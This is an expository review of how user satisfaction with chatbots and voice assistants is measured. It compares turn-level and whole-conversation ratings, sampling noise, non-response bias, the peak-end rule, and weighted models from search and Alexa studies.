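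Many businesses ask whether the customer would recommend them. *Predicting Interaction Quality in Customer Service Dialogs* describes the Net Promoter Score as an attempt to reduce a satisfaction questionnaire to this one question. Customers answer from 0 to 10, and the score is the percentage who give 9 or 10 minus the percentage who give 6 or less. The answer may reflect the company's prices as much as its chatbot. Wording can limit this problem. The Elvis questions repeated "in this conversation" to keep users from rating their experience of the system as a whole.

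The survey also has to be shown at the right time, and a text chat may have no clear end. One of the Copilot conversations lasted 55,369 seconds, or more than 15 hours, though the average was just under an hour. A system that showed its survey after 30 minutes of silence could easily have interrupted that user halfway through the work. If it waited until the next day, the user might have forgotten the details. Timing also matters because people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one (the peak-end rule).

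Transfers make the end of a conversation harder to define. In the customer service calls that Stoyanchev and colleagues studied, the automated system handled some requests itself and passed others to a human agent. A survey at the end of a transferred call would measure satisfaction with both the system and the agent. To get a rating of the system alone, the company would have to ask before the transfer, when the customer still has no answer.

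### How noisy a single rating is

The Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams, collected end ratings outside the laboratory. Alexa users chatted with one of the teams' bots about whatever they liked, and Alexa then asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with the bot again. The users had no set task, so there was no task success to check the ratings against.

Weixin Liang, James Zou and Zhou Yu (2020) found in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* that such scores were too biased and variable to use raw, since one person's 3 may be another's 5. They proposed asking which of two conversations is better, and trained a program to make that comparison after filtering out ratings that looked unreliable. A comparison avoids differences in personal scales, but a user who has had only one conversation can't make it, so someone else or a program has to judge.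 Comparisons can also be unreliable, as *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* showed when its annotators agreed only weakly.

Paid participants also differ widely in how they rate. In *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021), programmers used the PARADISE questions to rate what they thought was a virtual assistant but was actually a hidden person. The harshest programmer gave an average of 1.5 out of 5, and the most generous gave 4.9. Differences between their conversations may explain some of that gap, but a small study's average could depend on which of these two people took part.

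The standard error shows how far an average is likely to be off by chance. It is s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and n is the number of independent ratings. About 95% of the time, the average will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For ratings from 1 to 5 with a standard deviation of 1.2, a plausible figure chosen for illustration, the margins are:

| Ratings | Standard error | 95% margin |
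|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.24 | ±0.47 |
| 100 | 0.12 | ±0.24 |
| 400 | 0.06 | ±0.12 |
| 1,600 | 0.03 | ±0.06 |

In the Copilot study, the summed satisfaction scores averaged 31.26 with a standard deviation of 3.65. With 34 conversations, the standard error of that average is 0.63 and the margin of error is about ±1.2 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many ratings.

Comparing two versions of a system takes more ratings because both averages are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 points, a team would need about 2,260 people to rate each version, or 4,520 in all. If each person rates both versions, differences in how harshly people rate largely cancel out. With a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two ratings, about 1,130 people would be enough. They should try the versions in random order, since experience with one may change how they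 use the other.

A Net Promoter Score is also noisy. If 50% of 200 customers are promoters and 20% are detractors, the score is 30, with a margin of about ±11 points. A rise from 30 to 36 the next month could easily be due to chance.

These calculations assume that each rating comes from a different person, but 20 people made the 80 TOOT calls, four each. Someone who dislikes synthetic voices will probably mark down all four of their calls. If ratings by the same person correlate at 0.5, the 80 ratings carry only as much information as 80 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 32 independent ones.

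### Who never gives an end rating

Collecting more ratings does not help if the users who respond don't represent all users. The user in Conversation A gets a room and may stay to answer a question, but the user in Conversation B gives up after an error message and would never see a survey that appears after a completed booking. A company with equal numbers of both conversations could get ratings almost entirely from A.

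Some of the users who skip the survey may be satisfied. Someone who got a bus time in 20 seconds has little reason to stay and answer it, while an angry customer may welcome the chance to complain. Non-response bias can therefore raise or lower the average rating, and the ratings alone don't show which.

Laboratory studies mostly avoid this problem by recruiting people and requiring them to answer, so their response rates are a poor guide to how often real customers would respond. The Communicator study came closer to normal use in 2001, when frequent travellers planned real trips, but they received a bonus for completing an itinerary. Its totals of 662 and 1,242 calls include only calls with a completed survey, so any callers who hung up in frustration and skipped the survey are missing from the satisfaction figures and the regression.

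Commercial call centres have even less control. Stoyanchev and colleagues note that collecting ratings from real customers is not always feasible, so they used outside annotators. Annotators can score a call that the customer abandoned, but only if the call is in the sample. The 120 calls in this study all had between 5 and 10 turns, which excludes callers who gave up almost at once and those who struggled on for longer. The average Interaction Quality was 4.3 for one company's calls and 4.4 for the other's, with very few low scores. Those averages may be right for medium-length calls, but they can't be taken as the quality of the whole service.

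The bias can be several times larger than the survey's margin of error. Suppose 1,000 people use a chat service and 200 answer the survey, giving an average rating of 4.2 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The margin of error is ±0.17. If the other 800 would have given an average of 3.4, the true average is 0.2 × 4.2 + 0.8 × 3.4 = 3.56, so the survey is off by 0.64 points, nearly four times its margin. Surveying 10,000 people with the same response rate would shrink the margin to ±0.05 but would not reduce the bias.

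Without any assumption about the 800 users who didn't answer, the true average could be anywhere from 1.64 (if they would all have given a 1) to 4.84 (if they would all have given a 5). A team can narrow that range by comparing the logs of people who answered with those of people who didn't. If the silent users had more errors or left without a booking more often, the survey average is probably too high. The team can also follow up with a random sample of the silent users, offering a small payment if necessary. It would learn more about that group from even 50 of these answers than from another thousand by people who always respond.

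## How far the two ratings diverge, and why

Conversations A and B contain the same six ratings, so any rule that ignores order gives them the same score. Rules that use order disagree about which was better:

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all turns | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Worst turn | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the worst turn and the last turn | 3 | 1 |
| Weights falling from 6 for the first turn to 1 for the last | 3.95 | 4.38 |
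| Weights rising from 1 for the first turn to 6 for the last | 3.38 | 2.95 |

The weighted score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 21, the sum of the weights. With falling weights, A gets (6×5 + 5×5 + 4×4 + 3×1 + 2×2 + 1×5) / 21 = 83/21 = 3.95.

Most people would probably prefer Conversation A because it ended with a room, but falling weights put B ahead because its third and fourth replies were better. If one assistant tended to produce conversations like A and another tended to produce conversations like B, a team comparing them could therefore pick either as the winner from the same ratings, depending on the weights.

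Which rule comes closest to users' own judgments depends on why the two kinds of rating differ. People may remember some turns better than others. Failures may count for more than successes, or a late failure may undo what earlier turns achieved. The two rating questions may also measure different things. More than one of these explanations can be true.

### How large the gap is

One of the few direct comparisons comes from film recommendation. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems*, hired outside annotators to rate three replies from each of 200 conversations and then each conversation as a whole. The turn and dialogue ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.54, and the turn ratings explained 29% of the variation in the dialogue ratings. The true correlation may be higher, because the annotators rated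 only three of the 12 or 13 turns in each conversation.

Siro and colleagues also trained programs to identify dissatisfying conversations from the turn ratings alone. The best one recognized every satisfying conversation in the test but only 56% of the dissatisfying ones. That is probably five out of nine, since the other programs' percentages for dissatisfying conversations are all multiples of a ninth. With so few conversations, the 56% is only a rough estimate.

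The dialogue ratings were, if anything, more favourable than the turn ratings. The annotators scored about three quarters of the conversations above 3, compared with 62% of the turns.

The laboratory study by Kiseleva and colleagues, which used Microsoft's voice assistant Cortana, found a gap in the other direction. Its 60 participants carried out 540 scenarios, such as picking a holiday destination, checking its weather, finding a hotel and getting directions. The paper that predicted satisfaction from logs did not use their ratings of the separate tasks, but a companion paper did. There, Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, report high satisfaction with the individual tasks but lower satisfaction with scenarios that combined several. Overall satisfaction had these correlations with the task ratings:

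| Summary of the task ratings | Correlation with overall satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 |
| Lowest | 0.69 |
| Highest | 0.71 |

Kiseleva and colleagues concluded that averaging task ratings cannot measure overall satisfaction. But the 0.50 correlation between the average and overall satisfaction is hard to believe. When a scenario has two tasks, the average is exactly halfway between the lowest and highest ratings. If these are Pearson correlations, the average must then correlate with overall satisfaction at least as strongly as the weaker of those two ratings, which correlates at 0.69. Four of the seven multi-task scenarios had two tasks. In the other three, the middle ratings would have had to correlate strongly and negatively with overall satisfaction to lower the combined figure to 0.50. Perhaps the correlations for the lowest, highest and average ratings came from different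 subsets of the data, or one of them is a mistake.

The other two figures still show a gap. Even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half the variation in overall satisfaction unexplained, and participants gave both kinds of rating in the same sitting, which should have made the two more alike. However, the narrower ratings were of tasks, which could take several turns, and neither paper has a rating for each turn.

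### Memory for the worst moment and the last

The peak-end rule comes from research on pain. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other added 30 seconds to the same 60, during which the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked to choose which trial to repeat, 22 participants (69%) picked the longer one, although it involved more total pain.

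In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (1996), Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern. They asked 154 colonoscopy patients and 133 patients being treated for kidney stones to report their pain every minute during the procedure. The patients' later judgments of total pain correlated with their pain at its worst and in the last three minutes. The procedure's length made little difference, a result known as duration neglect.

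*Memories of Colonoscopy* (2003), a randomized trial by Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, then tested whether a milder ending would change how patients remembered the procedure. The trial assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end. This prolonged the discomfort but made the final moments less painful (1.7 out of 10 instead of 2.5). Patients who had the longer procedure rated the whole experience slightly less unpleasant (4.4 instead of 4.9). This is good evidence that endings affect overall ratings, but the effect was only half a point.

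Averaging the worst and last turns is the simplest way to apply the rule to a conversation, and it gives A a 3 and B a 1. This average also ignores how long a problem lasts (duration neglect). If the user in Conversation A had needed five turns rated 2 to sort out the booking, instead of one, the mean would have fallen from 3.67 to 3.00, but the average of the worst and last turns would still have been 3.

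The rule is hard to test on conversations because users usually learn in the last turn of a booking whether they have a room, whereas patients don't learn in the last minute of a colonoscopy whether it was worth having. The user in Conversation B may rate it 1 because the error message is fresh in their memory, or because they have no room for Friday.

Adding a turn could show which explanation is better. Suppose the assistant in Conversation B followed its error message with a kind but useless apology, and the user rated that reply 4. The average of the worst and last turns would rise from 1 to 2.5. If real users gave the conversation the same low rating with or without the apology, the outcome would explain their rating better than that average.

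Duration neglect looks doubtful for conversations with a goal. In the Cortana data, Kiseleva and colleagues found a correlation of −0.49 between the number of queries and satisfaction, and the PARADISE studies often found that users preferred shorter calls. However, conversations often run long because something has gone wrong, so users may have disliked the errors rather than the length.

### The last query in a search session

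Research on web search offers more evidence about order. A search session is a series of queries that someone enters for one purpose, and each query with its results is roughly like a turn. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction*, had people do complex searches in a laboratory and compared their satisfaction with each query to their satisfaction with the whole session. Session satisfaction correlated most strongly with satisfaction with the last query, which they interpret as a recency effect, where recent events carry more weight.

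An earlier study found only a slight advantage for the last query. Jiang and Allan, in *Correlation Between System and User Metrics in a Session* (2016), used 80 sessions by 20 people, with about five queries in each. They scored each query by how many relevant results it returned and how near the top these were. After each session, the searchers rated how well they had done and how difficult the task was. The Pearson correlations were:

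| Query score used | Self-rated performance | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First query | 0.26 | −0.18 |
| Last query | 0.37 | −0.44 |
| Best query | 0.27 | −0.19 |
| Worst query | 0.35 | −0.36 |
| Average of all queries | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The last query correlated only slightly better with self-rated performance than the average of all queries did. With 80 sessions, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.53, so the differences in the table are too uncertain to rank these measures reliably. The last query stands out more for difficulty, but this could be because difficult tasks lead to poor final results, rather than because poor final results make tasks seem difficult. People working on a hard task are more likely to still be getting poor results when their ten minutes are up.

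These searchers also rated their own performance, which is not quite the same as satisfaction with the search engine, since someone may blame a bad session on their own choice of words. Liu and colleagues asked about satisfaction directly, so their result is more relevant here, but it shares the problem that the last query often determines whether the search succeeded.

Evidence from chatbots is thinner. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) used the emotional tone of people's messages to a chatbot to predict how happy they were afterwards. On conversations not used to fit the model, predictions were more accurate when the first, middle and last messages had separate weights than when all messages had the same weight, so the improvement was not just overfitting. This suggests that position matters, but happiness after a chat is different from satisfaction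 with the chatbot, and the comparison does not test the peak-end rule.

### Whether failures weigh more than successes

If users weigh failures more heavily, a conversation with one bad turn should get an overall rating below the mean of its turn ratings. For example, counting every rating of 1 or 2 twice lowers the score of both A and B from 3.67 to 3.13. This weighting cannot explain why a user would prefer one of them, since both contain the same failures.

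In *SENSE-7* (2025), people talked to AI systems in 695 conversations and rated the empathy of individual replies and then of the whole conversation. Conversations with a reply rated "poor" were rated 1.14 standard deviations lower overall. People were also less engaged in those conversations on all four of the study's measures.

A single poor reply may not have caused all of that difference. Harsh raters are more likely both to mark a reply as poor and to give a low final rating. Conversations with a poor reply were also longer (11.7 turns on average, compared with 9.5), which gave them more chances to contain one. Showing that failures weigh more than successes would also require comparing this effect with that of one unusually good reply. Empathy may also be a special case, since people were judging how the system treated them and considered empathy applicable to only 46% of the turns.

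The studies that compare the best and worst parts of a session disagree on whether the worst is more closely related to overall satisfaction. In Jiang and Allan's data, the worst query correlated more strongly with users' ratings than the best one did. In the Cortana study, the highest-rated and lowest-rated tasks correlated about equally with overall satisfaction (0.71 and 0.69). Kiseleva and colleagues suggest that one frustrating task can lower overall satisfaction, but that success with the main task can keep it high.

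Part of the disagreement may come from how much the ratings vary. When a system works well most of the time, nearly every conversation contains at least one excellent reply. The best turn in both A and B was rated 5, and the same would be true of most bookings. A best-turn rating that is almost always 5 can predict little, so the worst turn will look more important even if users weigh good and bad turns equally. Jiang and Allan similarly note that most sessions include a query that performs well.

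In a smaller study of 40 film recommendation conversations, *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) found that 96% of the relevant replies came from satisfying conversations, compared with 43% of the irrelevant ones. The annotators clearly classed 26 conversations as satisfying and six as dissatisfying, and disagreed about the other eight. Because most conversations were satisfying, a relevant reply could raise the odds of satisfaction only slightly, while an irrelevant one could lower them a lot. Even so, people often forgave an irrelevant suggestion, which makes sense for films because a user who has already seen one can just ask for another, whereas a hotel booked for the wrong weekend is harder to overlook.

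### When one turn undoes another

Users often rate a reply on the assumption that the next step will work. The third turn of Conversation B, for example, got a 5 for confirming the details of a booking that never happened, and that 5 still counts fully toward the mean turn rating.

Kiseleva and colleagues describe a similar case from Cortana's logs. A user with a stomach ache asked about medicine, found the nearest pharmacies and got more information about the second one. The user then asked whether "they" had a certain product, but the assistant could not connect the question to the pharmacy, even after the user named it. The first four requests had gone reasonably well, but the user still didn't know where to buy the medicine.

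Kiseleva and colleagues used examples like this one and the hotel search near San Francisco to argue that satisfaction with a whole dialogue cannot be reduced to satisfaction with separate queries.

Those logs had no ratings, but the companion paper reports ratings from the laboratory. Nearly all participants gave the highest score to the simplest scenario, checking the weather. Satisfaction was lower for scenarios with two or three tasks. Kiseleva and colleagues reasoned that Cortana's answers were about equally good at each step, so the drop must have come from losing the context and having to start again.

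Longer scenarios would get lower ratings even if no turn affected any other. If each step had a 90% chance of going well, six independent steps would all go well only 53% of the time. The three longest scenarios accounted for 1,355 of the 2,040 queries, so they had many more chances for something to fail. A better test would compare dialogues in which the assistant lost the context with dialogues that had an equally bad but isolated error. Neither paper reports this comparison.

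The results on effort support the idea more strongly. Participants said whether they had completed each scenario and whether it had taken a lot of effort:

| Type of use | Correlation of satisfaction with completion | Correlation of satisfaction with effort |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the phone, such as making a call | 0.59 | −0.64 |
| Web search | 0.10 | −0.65 |
| Dialogue with context, such as finding a hotel and directions | 0.10 | −0.80 |

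In the dialogues, satisfaction was closely related to effort but hardly at all to completion. Many participants apparently reached their goal but resented the work it took. They rated effort and satisfaction at the same time, and an annoyed person may exaggerate the effort, so the true relationship is probably weaker than −0.80. The result still fits the idea that people notice effort that builds up over several turns.

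Turn ratings can completely miss the extra work a mistake causes. Suppose that after the mistake in Conversation A, the user had to give the hotel, the dates and the room type again in three extra turns. The assistant handles each one correctly, and the user, judging each reply on its own, rates all three 5. The ratings are now 5, 5, 4, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5 and 5. The extra turns raise the mean from 3.67 to 4.11, even though they made more work for the user.

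Real users might rate the third repetition lower. Liu and colleagues found that satisfaction with one search query also depended on the other queries in the session, perhaps because earlier results set people's expectations. If this also happens in conversations, turn ratings already reflect some of the history. The gap between turn and dialogue ratings should then be larger when annotators rate each reply separately, as in Response Quality, than when users rate replies as they talk.

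### Two questions about different things

Some qualities appear only over a whole conversation. One annotator in the film studies complained that the system had good suggestions but "repeats itself over and over". Each suggestion might deserve a high rating on its own, because the repetition shows only when the turns are read together.

Siro and colleagues tried to find out which qualities matter at each level. Their conversations came from ReDial, a collection in which one person asks for film recommendations and another person, playing the part of the system, makes them. Annotators judged three replies per conversation for relevance and interestingness. They judged the whole conversation on four other aspects:

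- understanding, meaning whether the system grasped what the user wanted
- task completion, meaning whether the user finally accepted a suggestion
- efficiency, meaning whether a suitable suggestion came within the first three exchanges
- interest arousal, meaning whether the system got the user interested in an unfamiliar film

The 2023 study extended this from 40 conversations to 200 and added a satisfaction rating for each of the three replies. The Spearman correlations with satisfaction for the whole conversation were:

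| Level | Aspect | 40 conversations | 200 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Relevance | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Turn | Interestingness | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Turn | Satisfaction with the reply | not asked | 0.54 |
| Dialogue | Understanding | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Dialogue | Task completion | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Dialogue | Interest arousal | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Dialogue | Efficiency | 0.59 | 0.37 |

In the larger study, the three turn-level ratings together explained 31% of the variation in overall satisfaction. The four dialogue-level ratings explained 56%, and adding the turn-level ratings raised that only to 61%.

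However, the comparison favours the dialogue-level aspects, because they cover the entire conversation while the turn ratings cover about a quarter of it. When rating a reply, annotators saw only the exchange before it and the user's next message. Then, on a new page, they scored the four dialogue aspects and gave an overall rating, which they were told to base on those aspects. The aspect scores and the overall rating would have been closely related even if the annotators had been guessing what the users felt. The study therefore gives good examples of things that turn ratings leave out, but it probably exaggerates how much they matter.

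The film studies and the Cortana study conflict most clearly on effort. About 62% of the inefficient conversations in the larger film study were still satisfying, and annotators explained that extra turns didn't matter as long as the user got a suggestion. Cortana's users cared a great deal about effort. The annotators were reading someone else's conversation, so the extra turns took them almost no effort. Talking about films can also be enjoyable in itself, unlike repeating a hotel's name to a phone. Outside raters measuring dialogue satisfaction are therefore likely to be too forgiving of long conversations.

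### Early turns or late turns

Researchers disagree most about how a turn's position in the dialogue affects its influence on overall satisfaction. Several results suggest that late turns matter more, including the result for the last search query in Liu and colleagues' study. In both film studies, the last of the three rated replies was most closely related to overall satisfaction, and 10.8% of the annotators' comments mentioned success at the end.

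In other results, early turns matter more. Huffman and Hochster (2007), as cited by Jiang and Allan, predicted satisfaction with a search session from the quality of its first query, and early turns also weighed more in ConvSearch, a dataset of search conversations. Many formulas for scoring search sessions give later queries less weight, on the theory that people pay less attention to them. The falling weights in the table for A and B follow the same idea. In Jiang and Allan's data, removing the discount on later queries changed correlations with users' ratings by at most about 0.02 for the two formulas that also corrected for session length. But the discount was mild, with the fifth query still counting two thirds as much as the first.

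Some of these findings may be compatible, because a turn can predict satisfaction without influencing it much. If a topic is hard to search for, all the queries in the session will tend to return poor results. The results of the first query then predict how satisfied the user will be, even if the user has forgotten them by the end. In very short sessions, the first query may also be the last, so the two positions can't be separated.

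People usually end a conversation when they have what they want or when they give up, so the last turn tends to reveal the outcome. If users cared only about results, we would expect the last turn's rating to correlate strongly with the dialogue rating, even if they remembered every turn perfectly.

The type of task also seems to matter. *Cascade or Recency* (2020) combined declining attention and the greater weight of recent queries in one family of formulas for search sessions. The balance between the two varied greatly with the difficulty and complexity of the task. This is probably the best available explanation for the conflicting results, so weights fitted to simple searches may be wrong for complicated ones.

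The content of a turn can matter more than its position. When Siro and colleagues looked at dissatisfying conversations separately, the second of the three rated replies was the most useful for identifying them, and the first and third were among the least useful. Recommendations usually began at the second reply, after the system had asked about the user's tastes, so this was its first chance to make a bad one. The data included only about 50 dissatisfying conversations, so that ranking could change in another sample.

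An experiment could separate the effect of a mistake's position from that of the conversation's outcome by varying only when the mistake occurs. In one version of Conversation A, the assistant would book the wrong weekend near the start, and in another, just before the end. Both versions would have the same number of turns and finish with the right room, and users would answer only the final question. If users who saw the mistake late gave lower ratings, that would show that order itself affects ratings. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, about 250 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points.

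## Calculating a conversation rating from turns, and tracing it back to them

Some teams have ratings of single replies and want to know how satisfied users were with whole conversations, while others have only conversation ratings and want to know which replies to fix. To calculate a conversation rating from turn ratings, a team has to decide how much weight to give each turn. Tracing a conversation rating back to individual turns is harder, because many different sets of turn ratings can produce the same conversation rating.

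### Search conversations with ratings at both levels

In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) collected turn-level and dialogue-level ratings from the same users. Their dataset, ConvSearch, contains 1,131 conversations in Chinese. Over 45 days, 51 university students and staff asked about things they wanted to know. Another 25 people acted as the search assistant, looking up the answers online and typing them into the chat. Most conversations had about three or four replies.

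After each conversation, the user rated every reply from 0 to 4 and then rated the conversation as a whole. Nine outside raters, in groups of three, also read conversations from start to finish and rated the turns and then the whole conversation, trying to put themselves in the user's place.

At first, the outsiders agreed with each other slightly less than chance would predict (a Fleiss' kappa of about −0.13 at both levels). Much of the trouble was in telling a 3 from a 4. Chu and colleagues asked them to reconsider the disputed ratings twice, the second time after seeing each other's scores. This raised kappa to 0.37 for turns and 0.40 for dialogues, but brought the outsiders only a little closer to the users:

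| How often the outsiders' median matched the user's rating | Turns | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings, five grades | 38.7% | 33.3% |
| After two rounds of revision, five grades | 42.1% | 35.9% |
| Original ratings, with grades 3 and 4 merged | 68.3% | 61.6% |

Chu and colleagues conclude that outsiders rate turns more reliably than dialogues, but the evidence is weak. They do not say how many conversations the outsiders rated, but the proportions they report fit 159 dialogues and 682 turns. With samples that small, the difference between 38.7% and 33.3% could be due to chance.

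In 33 conversations, the outsiders and the user were at least two grades apart, and in 29 of these the user gave the lower rating. The most common complaint was that a reply was too short to be useful. Two users objected to slow replies, which someone reading a finished transcript would hardly notice.

### Giving turns different weights

Chu and colleagues predicted the dialogue rating from a weighted average of the turn ratings. The weight of turn t was

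w_t = λ · exp(a(t − τ)²) / Σ exp(a(u − τ)²) + (1 − λ) / N

where the sum runs over every turn u. If λ is 0, all turns count equally. Otherwise, a and τ determine whether the weights rise, fall, or have a peak or a dip at turn τ.

The test of a formula was whether it gave the higher score to the better of two conversations by the same user, one rated 3 or 4 and the other 2 or less. Guessing would be right half the time. Comparing conversations by the same user keeps harsh and generous raters from distorting the result.

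The formula did best when early turns had more weight. In such short conversations, the first reply probably answers the user's original question and later ones deal with follow-ups, so the result may not apply to a long booking dialogue. When the formula used the average of the outsiders' ratings for each turn, position weights raised accuracy only from 66.5% to 68.0%. Chu and colleagues seem to have chosen the weights by their accuracy on the test pairs, which would exaggerate the gain, but they did check that weights based on a random number helped less.

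The best conversion also gave extra weight to high turn ratings. It changed the grades 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 1, 4, 4, 20 and 60, so that one 4 counted as much as three 3s. Chu and colleagues suspect that the outsiders' low ratings were less trustworthy than their high ones. If so, the conversion corrects for unreliable raters and shows little about how users form an overall opinion, so it is weak evidence against the idea that failures weigh more than successes.

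### Stopping because of success or frustration

Satisfying conversations in ConvSearch averaged 3.15 replies, compared with 2.62 in dissatisfying ones. In the Cortana and PARADISE studies, by contrast, longer conversations were usually less satisfying. The difference probably comes from what people were doing. Someone who gets a good answer to a question may think of another, but someone who has booked a room has little reason to keep talking.

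Chu and colleagues therefore built a model of when users continue:

P(continue after turn t) = p_t(1 − s_t)

p_t is the probability that the user still has patience, and s_t is the probability that the user already has enough information. The user continues only if they still have patience and don't yet have enough information. With p_t = 0.9 and s_t = 0.3, the chance of another turn is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 63%.

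Conversation length is hard to interpret because users stop either when they are satisfied or when they lose patience. A fairly satisfied user with p_t = 0.8 and s_t = 0.5 has a 40% chance of continuing, and so does an impatient one with p_t = 0.5 and s_t = 0.2. Conversations A and B both end after six turns, although one user has a room and the other has given up. The model can't distinguish such cases without the turn ratings. It also uses the length of the replies and, in one version, their position. The effect of each reply on s_t fades as the conversation goes on, but its effect on p_t does not, so a tiresome reply at the start still reduces patience at the end.

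Chu and colleagues fit the model by choosing the parameters that made users' actual decisions to continue or stop most likely across all conversations. Suppose the model gives a user an 80% chance of continuing after the first reply, 70% after the second and 40% after the third. If the user stops after the third, the probability of that sequence is 0.8 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.336. This step requires no dialogue ratings. The predicted rating then combines the patience left at the end of the conversation with the values of s_t during it.

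### The rater matters more than the formula

The table shows how often each method picked the better-rated of two conversations:

| Method | Outsiders' turn ratings | User's own turn ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 64.6% | 86.3% |
| Weights based on position | 67.1% | 87.4% |
| Best weighted formula, with adjustments for length | 69.6% | 88.3% |
| Patience and satisfaction model | 70.1% | 86.9% |

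With the outsiders' ratings, the most elaborate model gained 5.5 percentage points over equal weights. Switching to the user's own ratings gained 17 to 22 points with every method. A team that can get turn ratings from its users would therefore gain more by collecting them than by refining a formula for outsiders' ratings.

The advantage of users' own ratings is probably smaller than it looks. Users rated all the turns just before they rated the whole conversation, so they may have based the overall rating on the scores they had just given. Chu and colleagues acknowledge this and think it explains why the patience model did no better than simple weights on the users' ratings. Asking half the users for the overall rating first would show how large the effect is.

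The outsiders' own dialogue ratings picked the better conversation 64.6% of the time, the same as the equal-weight average of their turn ratings. This rose to 69.0% after the groups met to discuss their disagreements. A team that has to rely on outsiders can do about as well without the meetings by collecting turn ratings and combining them with a weighted formula.

### Amazon's models for Alexa

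A team can also train a model on conversations with known dialogue ratings instead of choosing a formula. In 2019, *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* did this with 1,042 ratings from ten people, five of them new to Alexa. One model predicted each turn's Response Quality (RQ). A second model used the average of those predictions, along with other signals such as the speech recognizer's confidence score, to predict the user's rating of the dialogue.

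Adding the average turn rating raised the second program's accuracy from 68% to 79% at separating satisfying from dissatisfying dialogues. Its correlation with users' ratings rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. The gain in accuracy is less impressive given that a simpler program reached 73% without the average and the test used only about 100 dialogues.

An average gives every turn the same weight. In 2020, Bodigutla and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that learned the weights while predicting both kinds of rating. They had 3,129 dialogues with 20,167 turns, from two versions of the system. Experts had rated the turns with RQ, and users had rated the dialogues. The network works in three steps:

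1. It processes the words of the whole dialogue, along with clues such as whether the user repeated a request, and predicts an RQ score for each turn.
2. An *attention* step assigns each turn a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the network uses them to average the predicted scores.
3. It combines this average with a numerical summary of the whole dialogue to predict the user's rating.

The network learns by reducing its errors on both tasks at once. Since users' ratings are less consistent than experts', Bodigutla and colleagues did not want errors on the two to count equally. They minimized

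L_t / (2σ_t²) + L_d / (2σ_d²) + log σ_t + log σ_d

where L_t and L_d are the average squared errors for turns and dialogues, and σ_t² and σ_d² are noise levels that the network learns along with everything else. A noisier task gets a larger σ² and so counts for less. The log terms stop the network from making both σs huge and ignoring its errors.

The learned noise level was 1.2 times as high for dialogues as for turns, so an error on a dialogue counted about 83% as much as an error on a turn. Bodigutla and colleagues interpret this to mean that users' dialogue ratings vary more. But for a given error L, the expression is smallest when σ² equals L, so a high σ² may mean only that the network does the task poorly, perhaps because it lacks information that mattered to the user.

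The joint model's correlation with users' dialogue ratings was 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier model, which used the plain average. Each figure has a margin of about ±0.06, so the two ranges overlap. A similar network trained without turn ratings reached 0.66, which suggests that much of the improvement came from processing the words of the conversation. On dialogues from the second system alone, the earlier model correlated better (0.70 to 0.65), but the test included only 96 of these dialogues.

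### How much the learned weights changed

Bodigutla and colleagues illustrate the attention step with a 12-turn conversation. The user asks about the film *Hustlers*, requests its soundtrack but gets the wrong music, and then tries to find a cinema showing it but keeps hearing about *Joker*. The model correctly classified the dialogue as dissatisfying and gave most of the bad turns more weight than the good ones.

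The weights differ only slightly, though, ranging from 0.073 to 0.090, when equal weights would be 0.083. The plain average of the predicted turn scores is 2.65 and the weighted average is 2.54, so the attention step barely changed the result in this example.

Weights this similar cannot account for a single decisive failure. The unwanted cab booking, for example, had turn ratings of 5, 5 and 1 and a dialogue rating of 1. Giving the last turn 1.23 times the weight of each of the others, the ratio of 0.090 to 0.073, would lower the average only from 3.7 to 3.5. The last turn would need 75% of the total weight to bring the average down to 2. The network may still predict the dialogue rating correctly from its summary of the whole dialogue, but then the attention weights would not explain the prediction.

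The model also failed on the restaurant dialogue in which the user got no table but still gave a 4, predicting 2.3. Most people would find that a reasonable guess. Better turn weights would not have helped, because nothing in the model's input showed that this user was generous. A record of the user's past ratings might have. Chu and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing only conversations by the same user, but a company that wants to know whether a particular customer is unhappy can't always do that.

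### One end rating fits many sets of turn ratings

Suppose a user rates a three-turn conversation 3 out of 5, and this is the average of the ratings they would give the three replies. The turn ratings must then add up to 9. Whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 can do this in 19 ways, including 3, 3, 3; 5, 3, 1; and 1, 3, 5. The conversation rating alone therefore cannot show whether the conversation was mediocre throughout, started badly or ended badly.

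The user's behaviour can narrow this down. If the user rephrased the request after the second reply, that reply was probably the worst of the three, which leaves five possibilities. If the user also thanked the system warmly for the third reply and we take that as a 5, the only possibility left is that the replies rated 3, 1 and 5, in that order.

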